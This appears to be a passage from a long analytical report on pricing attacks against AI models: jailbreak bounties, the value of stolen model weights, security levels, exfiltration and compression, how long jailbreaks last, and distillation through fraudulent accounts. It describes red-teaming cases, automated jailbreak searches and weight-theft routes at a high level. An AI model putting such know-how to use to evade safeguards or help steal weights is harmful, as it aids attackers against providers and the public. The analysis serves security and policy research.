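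The post is more persuasive when it objects to the eligibility rule that an attack must work at least half the time, since a terrorist group might need a jailbreak to work only once. A jailbreak that works on 5% of attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 independent attempts. The provider may close the account first, but a patient attacker can open another. OpenAI applies the 50% rule to attacks on agents, where the success rate matters more because the attacker may get only one chance with each victim.

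Vendors have a practical reason for such rules. Google says its staff can't always tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred tries. A jailbreak that works on 5% of attempts is therefore hard for a vendor to check but still useful to an attacker, and the bounty will undervalue it.

The post's other main complaint is that secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing which reports a vendor accepted or why. Anthropic and OpenAI make participants in their biology programmes apply and sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic forbids them to reveal even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it agrees. Google, by contrast, says "we buy bugs, not silence", although it doesn't buy jailbreaks. There is a good case for not publishing a method that gets a model to help with biological weapons. But researchers usually get publicity for a discovery, so part of Anthropic's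 $35,000 compensates them for losing it. Secrecy also makes the advertised prices harder to interpret, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they have paid the maximum.

The most serious objection is that a jailbreak can be worthless to sell and still be very dangerous. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people isn't trying to make money, and will make none or lose some. AISI found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure to recover a virus as non-experts with only the internet. For example, if one in ten of the internet-only group could do it, about one in three of those with models could. That is a large effect, although a written plan is a long way from a weapon because carrying it out takes equipment and practical skill.

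Suppose one additional universal jailbreak raises the chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. If the increase is one in a million, the expected harm is $10,000 and OpenAI's $50,000 reward is generous, but at one in 100,000 the expected harm is $100,000 and the reward is too low. Nobody knows the real probability to within a factor of ten, so nobody knows how large the reward should be.

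Even if a vendor expected a jailbreak to cause $100,000 of harm, paying that much for it wouldn't necessarily make sense. If a model has 20 equally good jailbreaks and the vendor fixes one, an attacker can use any of the other 19, so the risk hardly falls. A high reward makes more sense for a well-defended model with few jailbreaks left, which may be why the largest rewards are for biology.

A low market price for jailbreaks doesn't protect against terrorists who can't find one themselves. They might be willing to pay millions for a jailbreak, but if experts can produce one in seven hours, the price may be only a few thousand dollars.

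## The view that model weights are a strategic asset no market prices

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, without jailbreaks, accounts or stolen keys. The company that trained it can't see their requests or cut them off. RAND (2024), whose report on protecting weights draws on interviews with 32 experts, calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because they contain the result of its spending on data, research and computing power.

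People who see weights as a strategic asset argue that states will spend far more to get them than exploit prices suggest. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect theirs. According to Protothema's summary of the article, training the most powerful models costs billions of dollars, and a thief could get many of their capabilities without paying for the development.

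The thief also escapes the safeguards that run alongside a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Fable 5 runs behind broader classifiers and Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

Some former US security officials want the government to intervene. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks the United States should treat these companies as strategic national assets. He fears that China could reach human-level AI first, on its own or through theft, and gain military and economic superiority.

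### The cost of training a replacement

One way to value stolen weights is by the cost of training an equally good model. A buyer who could train one has little reason to pay more than that for the stolen weights, except to save time.

RAND's 2024 report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The "billions" in the Financial Times report cover computing infrastructure and staff as well as training, so they aren't the cost of training a single model. The example below assumes that training a current model costs $1 billion, a round number rather than a published estimate.

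The cost of matching any particular model falls quickly, because chips and training methods improve. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, puts the decline at about fourfold a year, citing the research group Epoch AI. If that rate holds, then:

**replacement value after t years = original training cost ÷ 4^t**

| Age of the model | GPT-4 | Assumed current model |
|---|---|---|
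| New | $78 million | $1 billion |
| Six months | $39 million | $500 million |
| One year | $19.5 million | $250 million |
| Two years | $4.9 million | $62.5 million |
| Three years | $1.2 million | $15.6 million |

On this estimate, weights lose half their replacement value every six months, but the $1 billion model would still take about three and a half years to fall to $7 million, the most Crowdfense offered for an iPhone exploit in 2024. The rate matters a great deal over longer periods. If costs fell by two-thirds a year instead, the model would still be worth $111 million after two years.

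Training cost can understate what a thief saves, because a developer also pays researchers and runs experiments that fail. But it can overstate the saving if the thief could get a similar model more cheaply by distillation or by waiting for an open-weight model to catch up. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as the company closes other routes with measures such as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation.

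Valuing the weights at replacement cost also assumes that the buyer could train a replacement. A country that can't get enough advanced chips might be unable to do so at any price, so the weights could be worth more than $1 billion to it.

### Income and strategic value

A thief could also value the weights by the extra income they would bring. For a company, this is roughly the additional monthly revenue, times the number of months until rivals catch up, times the share left after the cost of running the model. To take two invented examples, the weights would be worth $100 million if those figures were $50 million, eight months and 25%, but $4 million if they were $20 million, two months and 10%. No public evidence rules out either set of figures.

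The revenue is especially uncertain because the company can't say what it is selling, and customers or the original developer might recognise the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends forensic watermarks and finds them cheap and effective. These are hidden marks in the weights that let an owner show where a copy came from. A company that feared discovery could keep the stolen model for its own research, which might be more valuable than selling access but would leave no sales figures on which to base an estimate.

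The value to a state is even harder to price. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some of the encryption in use today. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports the agency's concern that an adversary who obtained these discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Many intelligence services would pay a great deal for that ability. However, US officials also said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

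The encryption example also shows how easy it is to confuse a model's value with the value of its output. A mathematical discovery may fit in a short document, which a spy could steal without stealing the weights. The discovery loses much of its value once the targets change their encryption. The weights would be worth more than the discovery only if the thief could use them to make further discoveries that its own models couldn't.

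A state's gain therefore depends on how good its own models are, how long the stolen one stays ahead and whether the victim notices and reacts. It also depends on whether the state wants the model itself or just to keep a rival from getting too far ahead, in which case sabotage might be cheaper. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a claim by the consultancy Gladstone AI that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

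Budgets at least limit what a state can pay. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its cyber operations, so it couldn't pay $1 billion for one model whatever the benefit. The US Defense Department's budget for cyber operations in 2020 was at least $3.7 billion.

Spending on protection might also indicate what the weights are worth. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, proposes government-owned data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. If the US built them, it would show that the government valued the security of its AI systems at least that highly. But this is only a proposal, and the sites would also protect against sabotage and tampering, so not all of the cost would reflect the value of the weights.

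### When running the model costs more than training it

Ord doubts that weights will keep getting more valuable. He considers a future in which developers stop scaling up training and instead use 100 times as much computing power on each answer. The weights would then be worth no more than those of a model like GPT-4, whose replacement cost keeps falling. A thief would still have to pay to run the model, and running it at the scale of leading companies would cost much more than training it.

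His rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computing power to answer questions improves a model as much as using roughly five times as much to train it. A hundredfold increase in running costs would therefore improve it as much as training it with 25 times the computing power. The stolen file doesn't include that improvement, so the thief must pay the same high price for each answer to get it.

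How much this reduces the saving depends on how heavily the thief uses the model. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $4 billion a year on running the model. A rival that stole the weights and served as many customers would spend $4 billion in the first year instead of $5 billion, a saving of 20%. An intelligence service that used the model 1% as much would spend $40 million instead of $1.04 billion, a saving of 96%. Ord's argument is therefore strong for a company that wants to compete with the owner, but much weaker for an intelligence service with a few important tasks.

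RAND treats running costs as a small obstacle, and in 2024 estimated them at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. It also gives a figure of $0.0065 per word, which must mean per thousand words. At $0.005 per thousand tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $50,000. Even if each answer took 100 times as much computing power, the cost would be $5 million.

The assumption that training spending levels off also looks doubtful now. Billions of dollars of investment are hard to reconcile with a plateau at the level of GPT-4, although some of that money pays for chips that also run the models. Ord himself discusses the possibility that developers use long computations to produce better training material. The results would end up in the weights, and a thief would get them without paying for the computation.

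A shortage of chips can make stolen weights more or less valuable to a country. It would struggle to run a stolen model for millions of people, but it would struggle even more to train its own. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model can then run "millions" of copies of it. A state that wanted only a few thousand copies might need less than 1% of those chips.

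The thief may also lack the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, though RAND thinks a thief might work it out from the weights. A large model also needs software that spreads the work across many chips, and engineers who can keep it running. Products such as coding agents need further software around the model. The owner keeps improving all of this after the theft, while the stolen copy stays the same.

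The weights also don't contain the knowledge needed to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A foreign AI company already has much of what is missing and could use stolen weights immediately, but a criminal gang has so little of it that its best option would probably be to sell the file.

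### What the theft would cost

RAND divides attackers into five groups by their skill and resources and defines a security level for each. A company at a given level should be able to stop most attempts by the corresponding group and by any weaker group.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, restricted access to sensitive data |
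| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, no copies of the weights on staff computers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for the weights, approval by several people for access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Strong network isolation, and some measures that aren't yet feasible |

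*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Such operations are rare even for the states that can carry them out. RAND's level 4 covers operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year.

RAND gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the AI software of a company with only level 1 protection, and the most capable state more than an 80% chance. Exploiting the flaw may be just one step towards stealing the weights. If a theft took five independent steps, with an 80% chance of success at each for the state and 20% for the amateur, the state would succeed about 33% of the time and the amateur about 0.03%.

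RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, lists 262 security controls against 31 kinds of attack and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. Together, the controls would give the company good protection against organised crime and its own employees, but they aren't designed to stop a determined state.

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic wrote in its August report that its protections, like those of every other leading AI developer, don't cover sophisticated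 insiders or state attackers with new zero-days.

Security budgets don't include the delays that better protection causes. Rosen told the Financial Times that cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access would slow down work on the models. Nevo adds that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. A company can therefore spend sensibly by its own standards and still leave the weights much less secure than its government would like.

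Exploit prices are a poor guide to what stealing model weights would cost a state. RAND gives the example of someone who judges a system's security by the $500,000 it might cost to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. A state with a large hacking programme already has such tools and people to maintain them, so one more operation costs it much less than that. Exploit prices can also greatly understate what a state would be willing to spend on the theft.

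RAND's argument leaves out the risk that the victim discovers the exploit chain, which would stop the state from using it against anyone else. If the chain would cost $7 million to replace and the chance of discovery is 20%, this risk adds $1.4 million to the expected cost of the operation. But a state with a 10% chance of stealing weights that would save it $1 billion could spend up to $100 million on the attempt, about 14 times the price of the chain, so the risk of losing the chain is unlikely to deter it.

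### Getting the file out

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and a thief stealing them over a network has to get all of that data past the owner's monitoring. The less data the owner allows to leave, the longer the theft takes.

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025 as part of its protections against non-state attackers. Its announcement, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, said the limits could use the size of the weights "to create a security advantage". An intruder would have to stay hidden for the whole transfer. If the chance of discovery is 1% each day, an intruder has a 90% chance of remaining undetected for ten days but only a 16% chance for six months. A six-month transfer would also cost the thief half the replacement value of the weights.

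*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests that these limits may protect less than their designers hope. In its model of a theft, compressing the weights first cuts the transfer time from months to days. The experiments used small open models, so a leading model might not compress as well, although the study found signs that larger models are easier to compress. The thief would also have to pay for further training to restore the model's quality, but this would cost a small fraction of the original training.

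Limits on network traffic don't stop an employee from carrying the data out of the building. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed much more about attacks that only states can carry out. For a state, recruiting an employee may be cheaper than breaking in, and exploit prices would not reflect that.

### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recovery. A Meta language model leaked in March 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its language models had leaked. Both spread online for free, and a leak like that destroys the weights' resale value.

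The evidence of theft by states is thinner. Gladstone told TIME it had heard from officials and data-centre operators about one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. TIME didn't report that the stolen material included weights.

The other known cases involve something less than the weights. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a software flaw to get an API key that gave them access to the restricted model Mythos Preview. According to rud.is, the model was reachable for about two weeks, but Anthropic says the contractors didn't get the weights.

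None of these cases includes a documented sale of a leading model's weights, so they provide no price to compare with the $1 billion estimate. A sale to a government might never become public. The closest thing to a posted price is 0DIN's $15,000 bounty for a way to extract a model's weights, but like other bounties, it doesn't measure what a thief would gain.

A thief would also have trouble finding buyers. Few organisations could make good use of the file, and those that could are mostly either large companies with a lot to lose in court or states that might steal it themselves. Each sale makes the weights less exclusive, and any buyer could pass them on.

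As with exploits, a seller struggles to prove that the weights are real without giving them away. The seller could let a buyer question the model before paying, but a dishonest seller could forward those questions to the owner's official service and send back the answers.

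## Can an exploit against a model stay exclusive, and for how long?

Stolen weights keep working whatever their owner does, but an exploit can lose value if the vendor fixes the flaw, someone else finds it, or the target goes out of use. Software exploits are expensive partly because this can take years. If it takes only weeks for AI models, the price of a phone exploit is a poor guide to the price of a jailbreak.

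### The expected-lifetime formula

Suppose an exploit earns its holder v a month for as long as it works and nobody else has it. Let a be the monthly rate at which others rediscover it, b the rate at which the vendor fixes it and c the rate at which the target becomes obsolete. If the rates are constant and independent, the chance that the exploit is still earning after t months is e^−(a+b+c)t. Adding up the expected income over all future months gives:

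**expected value = v ÷ (a + b + c)**

The expected lifetime is 1 ÷ (a + b + c), so an exploit with a total rate of 10% a month lasts ten months on average. The total can exceed 100%; a key that lasts a week on average has a rate of about 430% a month. The formula gives the value before subtracting the cost of finding or buying the exploit.

| | Phone exploit chain | Universal jailbreak | Stolen API key |
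|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, v | $200,000 (assumed) | $10,000 (assumed) | $3,000 (assumed) |
| Rediscovery, a | 4.8% (RAND's rate for one flaw, times ten) | 10% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| Fix, b | 7.3% for b and c together (same method) | 40% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) |
| Obsolescence, c | Included in b | 17% (from GPT-5.5's time in ChatGPT) | 20% (assumed) |
| Expected lifetime | 8.3 months | 1.5 months | 1 month |
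| Expected value | $1.7 million | $15,000 | $3,000 |

The phone column starts from RAND's 2017 averages, a lifetime of 6.9 years and a rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year, which imply a total failure rate of 1.2% a month for a single flaw. The table multiplies this by ten because a modern iPhone chain has about ten components and fails when any of them does. This assumes that every component fails at the same rate as a typical flaw in RAND's data and that nobody replaces broken parts. The true lifetime may be shorter, since Ellis thinks 6.9 years "almost certainly overstates" how long a flaw would last in 2026.

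A government that paid $7 million for 8.3 months of access would be paying about $845,000 a month, or less if the supplier kept the exploit chain working for longer.

The jailbreak column is mostly guesswork because AI companies don't publish how long jailbreaks last. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that an independent body publish how long each company takes to fix them. Under the table's assumptions, someone who could claim a $50,000 bounty for a jailbreak would make more by exploiting it only if it earned over $33,000 a month.

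Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long stolen keys last either. For a key, v and b also depend on each other, since heavier use earns more and alerts the owner sooner. Suppose a thief uses the key ten times as heavily, earns $30,000 a month and is ten times as likely to be noticed and cut off. The total rate rises from 100% to 640%. The key now lasts less than five days but is worth about $4,700 instead of $3,000, because the thief gets more of the money before another thief or a routine key change ends access.

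Rediscovery matters most to someone selling exclusive access. A criminal who uses a jailbreak privately loses nothing when someone else finds it, unless that person reports it or uses it so much that the provider notices. When *a* is set to zero, the jailbreak in the table lasts 1.8 months instead of 1.5.

### Where models differ from software

| Property | Installed software | Hosted model | Effect on an attack's price |
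|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | A rival has to find the same flaw to spoil it | Many different prompts can do the same job | Lowers it |
| Fixes | A patch usually removes the flaw | A fix may stop one prompt but not its variants | Raises it, if the holder can adapt |
| Reliability | The best exploits work almost every time | Success varies from run to run | Lowers it |
| Transfer | An iPhone exploit rarely works on Android | Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models | Raises it by adding targets, but makes rediscovery easier |
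| Control | Owners update millions of copies separately | One provider sees every request and can update at once | Lowers it |
| Replacement | Old versions stay in use for years | A model may leave a product within months | Lowers it |
| Proof | A demonstration can give the method away | The same, and the provider may see it too | Lowers it |

**Rediscovery.** For jailbreaks, whether a rival can find an equally effective prompt matters more than whether they find the same one. If a model has 100 equally good jailbreaks and a rival finds five, there is only a 5% chance that those five include a particular seller's jailbreak, but the rival no longer needs to buy it.

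On some models, such substitutes are very cheap to find. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, automatically combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, and 500 combinations guided by experts produced another 385. Finding one that worked cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Buyers have little reason to pay more than that for one of these jailbreaks, even if it would work for years.

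The same FAR.AI search found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of finding a jailbreak for either model above $14,200. A working jailbreak could therefore have some exclusive value, though experts may find others. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, writes that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, so FAR.AI's later failure to find a jailbreak doesn't contradict AISI's result.

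Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, 16 researchers submitted 110 attempted attacks, and 16 of the attempts exceeded the company's risk thresholds. VentureBeat reports that red teams, people hired or invited to test a system by attacking it, found seven universal exploits.

Some attackers have kept jailbreaks within a group for months. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly for fear of detection. Still, a prompt that a whole Discord group has isn't exclusive enough to sell at a broker's price.

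### What counts as a fix

A software vendor can usually find and change the faulty code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, so there may be no single line to correct. The provider can retrain the model, but this is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, say that safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier that checks prompts is much quicker to update.

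One study tested jailbreak detection on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining on the detector's own judgments, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. A service with a million harmless requests a day would still block 1,000 of them at that rate.

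The nine-month-old detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks, so most of the later ones must have resembled earlier ones. A jailbreak sold as "new" is therefore probably worth less to its seller. However, the prompts came largely from public sites, and the study assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Someone selling a private jailbreak would try to evade it, and might succeed much more often.

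Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company responded to one exploit. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. It brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

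The suspension would have cost a jailbreak's seller 19 days of income, even if the classifier hadn't covered that jailbreak. The Amazon technique probably had little resale value anyway, because Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests are right, v was close to zero.

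The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This gives a provider a reason to leave some minor jailbreaks unfixed, whereas a software vendor usually has no such reason to withhold a patch. Those jailbreaks last longer as a result, but they are no more useful.

Fixes also vary in how much they cover. OpenAI blocked the specific GPT-5.6 attacks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture after testers found one universal jailbreak, because a patch wouldn't have been enough.

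If the holder of the jailbreak in the table can adapt it after three of every four fixes, b falls from 40% to 10%. The expected lifetime rises to 2.7 months and the value to $27,000, minus the cost of the extra work. But a fix can stop jailbreaks that its designers have never seen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A seller's jailbreak could then stop working because someone reported another of the same class.

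### Attacks that work only some of the time

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. Combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, the flaws let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

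Most attacks succeed far less often. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections found on real web pages. Only five of 800 trials on closed-source models succeeded, compared with 50 of 1,200 on small models. At the closed-source rate, a planted instruction that 10,000 agents read could still succeed about 60 times. But the study recorded detection in 201 of the 800 trials, which at the same scale would mean about 2,500 warnings to the provider.

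Someone using a jailbreak can try again after a failure, but each failure may get their account banned. If the chance of a ban is 5% per failure, a jailbreak that works on 20% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding before a ban, while one that works on 2% has only a 29% chance. New accounts are cheap, but every failed attempt gives the provider another example of the attack.

Developing an attack is risky for the same reason. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biology safeguards with account bans switched off. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI thinks an ordinary attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually banned.

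A jailbreak's severity score isn't a reliable proxy for its price. Anthropic's proposed scale rates an attack as less severe if it needs many retries, and a buyer would presumably pay less for it too. But the scale rates a method as more severe if it is already widely known online, even though a buyer can then get it for free.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker can avoid the provider's monitoring by developing the attack on a different model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading systems. The researchers could fail as many times as they liked on their own machines.

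A jailbreak that works on three companies' models is worth more than one that works on a single model, and a fix by one company is less likely to make it useless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality terms of current bounty programmes may stop a finder from telling other affected companies, so the attack could keep working on two companies' models after the third had fixed it. The companies have an agreement to share such information, but the public can't see how much they use it.

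Transfer also helps rivals, who can search for attacks on the same free models. It is far from universal, since FAR.AI's search broke only two of the four models. A seller who promises that an attack will work everywhere will probably struggle to charge more for it without testing it everywhere, and those tests expose the attack to more providers.

### One copy that its provider watches

Some providers respond quickly. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent attack within one business day of CAISI's report. The security company Aurascape reported another flaw in the agent on 4 August 2025, and says OpenAI confirmed it that day and patched it within two weeks. These times run from the report to the fix, so they don't show how long an unreported attack would last.

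A provider may discover a jailbreak without anyone reporting it, because the attacker has to send it to the provider's servers. A phone's vendor rarely gets that much evidence of an exploit. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it accompanies, attaches it to questions known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor found some new kinds of attack that their ordinary detector missed. But it wrongly flagged 1% of cases, so it is probably more useful for alerting staff than for blocking customers automatically.

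Other companies respond slowly or not at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and got only an automated reply. The report included screenshots with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

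If a provider's neglect cuts *b* from 40% to 2%, and rivals are no more likely to find the jailbreak in the table, it lasts 3.5 months and its value rises to $35,000. But on a model where a search costs $58, *a* could easily be 100% per month, and the jailbreak would then stay exclusive for less than a month on average. The slow provider would give criminals longer to use the attack, but the seller would have little exclusivity to sell.

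### Models that leave after six months

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT that October. A jailbreak that worked only on that model in ChatGPT would last about six months at most, even if it stayed secret. Exploits against phones and other software can work for much longer because people keep using old devices and unpatched versions.

A planned retirement doesn't fit the constant rate c very well, because the jailbreak's value depends on how much time the model has left. With T months remaining and a combined rate h for rediscovery and fixes, the value is:

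**expected value = v × (1 − e^−hT) ÷ h**

If h is 50% a month, as in the table, a jailbreak is worth 1.9 months of income when the model has six months left, but 0.8 months when it has one month left. Sellers should therefore want to sell soon after a launch, when buyers have had the least time to see whether the attack survives.

Developers may still have access to a model after OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT, and the next model may have the same weakness. If half of all jailbreaks also worked on the replacement, c would fall from 17% to about 8%, but the lifetime in the table would rise only from 1.5 to 1.7 months, because fixes would still end most jailbreaks before the model was replaced.

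### Showing a buyer that it works

Like the seller of a phone exploit, the seller of a jailbreak has to prove that it works without revealing it, and a prompt is even easier to copy. The seller could keep the prompt hidden and send back only the model's answers to the buyer's questions. But the buyer couldn't tell whether those answers came from the target model or from one without safeguards. Running the jailbreak in the buyer's account would settle that, but it would also reveal the prompt.

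A jailbreak that works only some of the time is harder to test. Suppose a buyer runs one ten times and agrees to pay if it works at least five times. A jailbreak that works half the time would fail this test 38% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time would pass about 3% of the time. More runs would give a clearer answer, but on a hosted model each run gives the provider another chance to notice the jailbreak.

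Payment in instalments would protect the buyer, as it did when Hacking Team bought exploits. But at the rates in the table, the jailbreak has only a 51% chance of still working and being exclusive after a month, so the seller would have to ask for more at the start, which a cautious buyer wants to avoid. A subscription to a service that keeps finding new jailbreaks makes more sense for both than a single sale.

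### Flaws that resist repair for years

The comparison with software still partly holds, because weaknesses in models can last a long time. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and Davies says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. Prompt injection has also been hard to fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think bounty programmes could help with attacks on safeguards the way disclosure helps secure ordinary software. If so, private knowledge of a technique should also have some value, since the company can't fix what it doesn't know about.

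An attack can stop being exclusive long before the weakness it exploits is fixed. Suppose a jailbreaking technique works for three years on average. A criminal earning $10,000 a month from it would expect to make $360,000. If others discover it at a rate of 20% a month, it stays exclusive for only 4.4 months on average, so a buyer who needs exclusivity would pay at most $44,000. A lasting weakness is therefore worth more to people who use it, or who can keep finding new ways to exploit it, than to someone selling one prompt.

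An attack on a product that customers install themselves, built on a rarely updated open-weight model, is probably the closest match to a long-lived software exploit. The attacker can practise on a private copy without setting off any warnings. A fix for one customer doesn't protect the others, and the old model may stay in use for years. Such an attack could last as long as an exploit for a neglected router, though its price would depend on what the product can access.

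## Are there cheaper ways to get the same model?

An exploit can stay secret for years and still sell for little if its buyers have another way to get what it provides. The most a buyer should pay for a stolen model is:

**highest price = cost of the best substitute + extra value of the stolen model over that substitute**

Suppose a company could earn $500 million with a rival's model, but could also spend $30 million on a copy that would earn $490 million. It should pay at most $40 million for the original. Alternatives also limit what an attacker should pay for a jailbreak, and one alternative is an open-weight model with few safeguards.

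### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible next word. Customers usually can't see those probabilities, so a rival company trains on the written answers instead, after discarding the bad ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers and use the grades in further training.

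Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It says they had over 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 690 per account, which wouldn't look strange for a busy developer. The pattern showed up only across accounts, in shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times.

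MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. Moonshot wanted that too, along with data analysis, image recognition and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek, whose campaign was much smaller, used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Reasoning is especially useful for training, and US companies mostly hide it from customers. A jailbreak that exposes it could therefore be worth more to a rival AI company than to a scammer.

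Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges. Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices, or $0.85 per million. AISI ran long agent tasks, in which the model probably reread a lot of earlier text at a discounted rate. Distillation requires the model to generate more new text, so the last column assumes $10 per million tokens.

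| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $0.85 per million | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | $1,300–3,200 | $15,000–37,500 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $29,000–72,000 | $340,000–850,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | $111,000–276,000 | $1.3–3.25 million |
| All three | over 16 million | 166–414 billion | $141,000–352,000 | $1.7–4.1 million |

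The companies may have paid less than $4.1 million, because they went through resellers, who often charge less than the official price. Even the full amount is only 0.4% of the $1 billion assumed earlier for training a current model.

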